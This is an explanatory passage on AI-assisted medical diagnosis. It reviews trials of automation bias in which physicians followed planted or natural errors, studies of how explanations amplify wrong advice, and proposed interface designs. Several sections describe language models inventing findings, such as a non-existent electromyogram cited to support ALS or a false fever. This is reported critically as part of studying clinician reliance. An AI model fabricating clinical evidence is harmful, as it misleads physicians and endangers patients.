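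A language model instructed to find weaknesses may also invent one when the diagnosis is sound, or support its objection with a finding that the patient doesn't have. A false fever like the one in Everett and colleagues' trial could lead a critique to favour pneumonia over a better explanation.

Unjustified objections matter more when physicians are usually right. Suppose a model objects to 90% of wrong diagnoses and 30% of right ones. If the physician is right in 60 of 100 cases, the model raises 36 justified objections and 18 unjustified ones. If the physician is right in 90 cases, it raises 9 justified objections and 27 unjustified ones, so three-quarters of its objections are mistaken. The model objects to right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates in both settings, but the physician has much more reason to ignore it in the second.

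A model that stayed silent on minor points would at least raise fewer objections. Gertner wanted a critic to leave out trivial differences and anything the physician already knew. A language model could follow the same rule by commenting only when a difference would change a test or treatment. It would point out a missing scan, but not argue over whether heart failure belongs third or fourth on the man's list.

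Finally, a model that only criticises the physician's list may leave out a correct diagnosis it could have given. Evidence for and against each diagnosis may be enough to move the right disease up from third place, but if the physician has left it off the list, criticism of the others may show only that something is wrong. In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, participants without AI failed to include the right kidney disease among their three diagnoses in about 63% of evaluations. A model restricted to the diseases on their lists could not have named the right one in those cases.

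The software can both ask and tell. It could first ask the physician about the knee operation and the calf, then wait for a revised list. If embolism was still missing, it could name the disease and recommend a scan. This would give the physician a chance to work out the diagnosis without making the man's care depend on whether they did.

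## What happens when the model is wrong

The model will sometimes be wrong, whether it gives an answer or criticises one. Average scores don't show what physicians do when this happens, as with the 8% of cases that got worse in Everett and colleagues' trial.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives the counts behind one such average. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an image-reading AI's answer and could then revise their own. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 26 percentage points. But the counts imply that the clinician was initially right and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 assessments. In 13 of those, about 30%, the clinician switched to a wrong diagnosis. In the other 33 switches from right to wrong, the AI had agreed with the right diagnosis, so wrong advice can't explain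 them.

If we leave aside losses of that second kind, the misleading rate is the product of two shares:

*m* = *w* × *s*

Here *w* is the share of the physician's correct diagnoses on which the model is wrong, and *s* is the share of those that the physician abandons. If *w* is 5% and *s* is 30%, *m* is only 1.5%, which hardly shows in an average. A better model lowers *w*, but physicians who learn that a model is usually right may check it less, which would raise *s*. To measure *s*, researchers need many cases in which the model is wrong, and the simplest way to get them is to plant errors.

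### The Lahore trial

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered writing prompts and evaluating answers. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes. For each one, they could use their usual resources and either consult or ignore a recommendation from GPT-4o.

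One group got GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they used much the same scoring as Goh and colleagues.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
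|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences understate the effect of a single error, because half the vignettes contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three vignettes, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. If the errors affected only those physicians, they lost about 40 points on each flawed vignette. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that physicians who opened a flawed recommendation often followed it.

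So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect these physicians. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. There was also no group without GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. A model that is badly wrong on half its cases is much worse than the models physicians now use. In ordinary work they would meet errors less often, which might leave them less alert to each one.

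### A test that nobody had done

Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that worsened during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, as support, although the physicians had never been given one.

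The real findings were enough to reject ALS. Drooping eyelids and weakness that varies over the day are typical of myasthenia gravis and unusual in ALS, and the antibodies also suggest myasthenia gravis. But a physician who believed the electromyogram had what looked like strong evidence for ALS, because neurologists do use that test to diagnose it.

A physician could catch the error by weighing the diagnosis against the symptoms, which requires knowing both diseases, or by looking for the electromyogram in the vignette, which requires only rereading it. The second check takes seconds with a one-page case. In a hospital record of several hundred pages it could take a long time, and a physician who didn't find the test might assume someone had filed it elsewhere. Software could instead link each finding in the model's argument to an entry in the record and mark any finding without one.

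### Biased predictions before language models

Physicians followed wrong advice from older systems too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They read two vignettes without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions that the researchers had systematically biased. About half also saw image-based explanations marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

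| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Change from an unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points, from Jabbour and colleagues.*

Without explanations, one biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as one standard prediction raised it. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Perhaps marking an area of an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the prediction but not whether the prediction is correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a similar visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant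 further gain.

Experience helps somewhat. Sánchez recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so even they were wrong more often than right when given a wrong suggestion. This is again a harsh test, since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

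### When outcomes contradict the AI

A physician who accepts a wrong answer might still discover the mistake from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

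| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly" / "barely" sensitive patients | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Rated its effectiveness for each group, out of 100 | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians' treatment choices helped make the labels look correct. They gave the drug to fewer "barely sensitive" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. Based on the table, physicians would have seen about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover and 48% of the others. To detect the error, they had to compare the two groups using only the patients they had treated.

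The second experiment is stronger evidence because it lacked this trap. About 70% of patients recovered, whatever their label and whether or not they got the drug. Physicians still rated the useless drug as fairly effective, especially for patients the AI had labeled sensitive.

However, the error can't all be attributed to the AI, because no group worked without labels and people often overrate a useless remedy when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may be reasonable for a physician who knows nothing about the disease. Participants didn't know whether anyone had validated the system, and they always saw the label before deciding.

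The task in these experiments was treatment, but a wrong diagnosis can also prevent the test that would expose it. If the physician accepts the model's diagnosis of pneumonia for the man with the new knee and orders no scan, there is no scan result that could contradict it. Outcomes in real care are also slower and less clear than they were in these experiments. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants noticed that the AI was failing, and they had no outcomes to learn from. The treatment experiments suggest that outcomes alone might not have helped them much.

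### How sure a physician should be to disregard the model

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, 2026) asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when an AI contradicted it. The average was 69% when the cardiologist had found coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% in the reverse case.

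As with the heart sounds, whether that is sensible depends on the AI's accuracy. With two possible answers and independent errors, a physician who disagrees with the AI is more likely to be right only if the physician's confidence is well founded and higher than the AI's accuracy. A cardiologist who is 69% confident and disregards an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right in only about 20% of such disagreements. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the cardiologist will be right in about 60% of them.

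In the first scenario, for each additional point of confidence in AI on a five-point scale, cardiologists wanted to be about 8 percentage points more confident in themselves before disregarding it. This makes sense if the AI deserves that confidence, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical. It is dangerous when trust doesn't match accuracy, as in the Lahore trial, where about 70% of physicians consulted a model that was wrong on half the vignettes.

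Few of the cardiologists would simply pick one of the two answers. They mostly said they would order further tests, ask a colleague or review the patient's records. This is a good way to settle a disagreement, but it takes extra work. The same paper analyses a trial of an AI that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The AI's reading differed from the cardiologist's on 113 of the 625 scans that both could interpret, so testing after every disagreement would mean more tests for almost one patient in five.

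These were also answers to a hypothetical question, and physicians under pressure may behave differently. Any such rule must use the physician's confidence from before they saw the AI's answer. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with AI support were right 62.5% of the time when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. A physician already persuaded by a wrong answer may feel too sure to check it.

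### Explanations as a safeguard

Developers often hope that physicians will spot bad reasoning if the model explains its advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students in China, who had to choose among five drugs for each of 15 patients. Students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and could revise their answers. The advice was right about 73% of the time.

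Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve accuracy on average if the model is right more than about 44% of the time, so they were worthwhile here. But they strengthened the influence of both right and wrong advice instead of helping students tell the two apart. The students had committed to an opinion before they saw the advice, but wrong explanations still swayed them.

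Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluency. A language model writes equally polished reasons for right and wrong answers, and people take good reasoning as a sign of a right answer. When the model was wrong, explanations did the most harm to competent students who were appropriately unsure, who lost 12.4 points. Weak students who were overconfident gained the most overall.

Practising physicians may be better at resisting a model's wrong answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the research Columbia described on AI explanations and the order of answers. In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 images of skin conditions, with predictions from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the prediction, while others also saw a map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation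 by a language model. In a separate experiment, 623 lay people were asked to tell harmless moles from melanoma.

With a language model's explanation, lay people gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the prediction, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The physicians improved whether or not the AI was right, which is encouraging, but they had few correct diagnoses to lose. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. If the rate was similar on the two or three images that the AI got wrong, the average physician initially got about 0.3 of them right.

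The explanations for lay people rarely contained invented signs. In one case, the AI had called a harmless but irregular mole melanoma, and the explanation correctly noted that the mole's two halves did not match and treated this as a sign of cancer. An error like that is harder to catch than the missing electromyogram because the findings are all real, so checking the record won't expose it. The reader has to know how much the finding should count.

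The format of the explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning helped most.

| | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no help |
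|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

*From Spitzer and colleagues. Ranges cover right and wrong explanations; for the list, "followed" means giving its first diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.*

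This seems to count against the ranked differential, which most designs in this field show. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diseases makes the list seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. But GPT-4's mistakes differed between formats. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in four when it reasoned step by step, and the extra errors may have been easy to believe. On cases where the output was equally right or equally wrong in every format, radiologists did about as well with the list (96%) as with the reasoning (94%). So the experiment is better evidence that step-by-step output helped overall than that its format made errors easier to spot.

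### Stated confidence and warnings

In a study by Khanna and colleagues, showing students a model's probabilities didn't protect them against persuasive explanations of wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with the probabilities, so the probabilities may have made things worse. A stated 70% can also help physicians discount doubtful answers only if the model is right in about 70% of the cases where it states it.

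A warning from outside the model did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians who had also had training in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six vignettes, and the recommendations for three of these contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

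If the whole benefit came from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 15 points on each, roughly half of the 28-point drop that errors seem to have caused in the first trial. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different physicians and models. This trial also can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light produced the benefit.

The traffic light probably detects planted errors better than those a model makes by itself. The researchers wrote the planted errors into ChatGPT's answer, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a model errs by itself, the case may be misleading, and other models may make the same mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong answer. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how often this happens.

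### What each design should do to an error

Most of these experiments kept one arrangement and varied the advice, so they show that wrong advice misleads physicians but not which arrangement reduces the harm.

| Design choice | Expected effect when the model is wrong | Tested with physicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician-first order | The physician has a considered answer to set against the error | Yes, but with image or sound classifiers, and with mixed results |
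| On-request display | Fewer physicians see the error | Only in part: errors still did harm in the Lahore trial, which had no default display for comparison |
| Display triggered by disagreement | The physician sees the error whenever their own answer is different | No |
| Critique or evidence without a recommendation | The physician has no answer to copy, but may yield to a wrong objection | No, only with lay people |

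Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before giving their own answer. To control for the effect of a second look, the researchers had everyone answer twice and hid the AI's output from the AI-first group the second time. Schlicker and colleagues found that answering first gave no such protection with heart sounds. Perhaps answering first helps against occasional errors but not against a system that fails on most cases, though the difference between the studies could also be chance. Nobody seems to have planted errors in a language model's differential diagnosis and compared the two orders.

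Showing a model's output only on request protects physicians who don't ask from its errors, but they may not be the ones who most need protection. If the results of Khanna and colleagues hold for diagnosis, explanations do the most harm to people who are competent but unsure and the most good to people who are wrong but certain. Physicians in doubt are the most likely to ask, so this design could show a persuasive error to those it would hurt most.

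A trigger based on disagreement needs a way to hold back bad advice. A check like the one in the second Lahore trial, in which other models rate the model's answer, could stop some errors before a physician sees them.

The false electromyogram could do as much harm in a critique. A physician who had correctly written "myasthenia gravis" might abandon it after reading that the test pointed to ALS. If the model instead listed the evidence for both diseases, the physician would at least see the antibodies and the drooping eyelids on the same screen as the supposed test result, and the conflict would be hard to miss.
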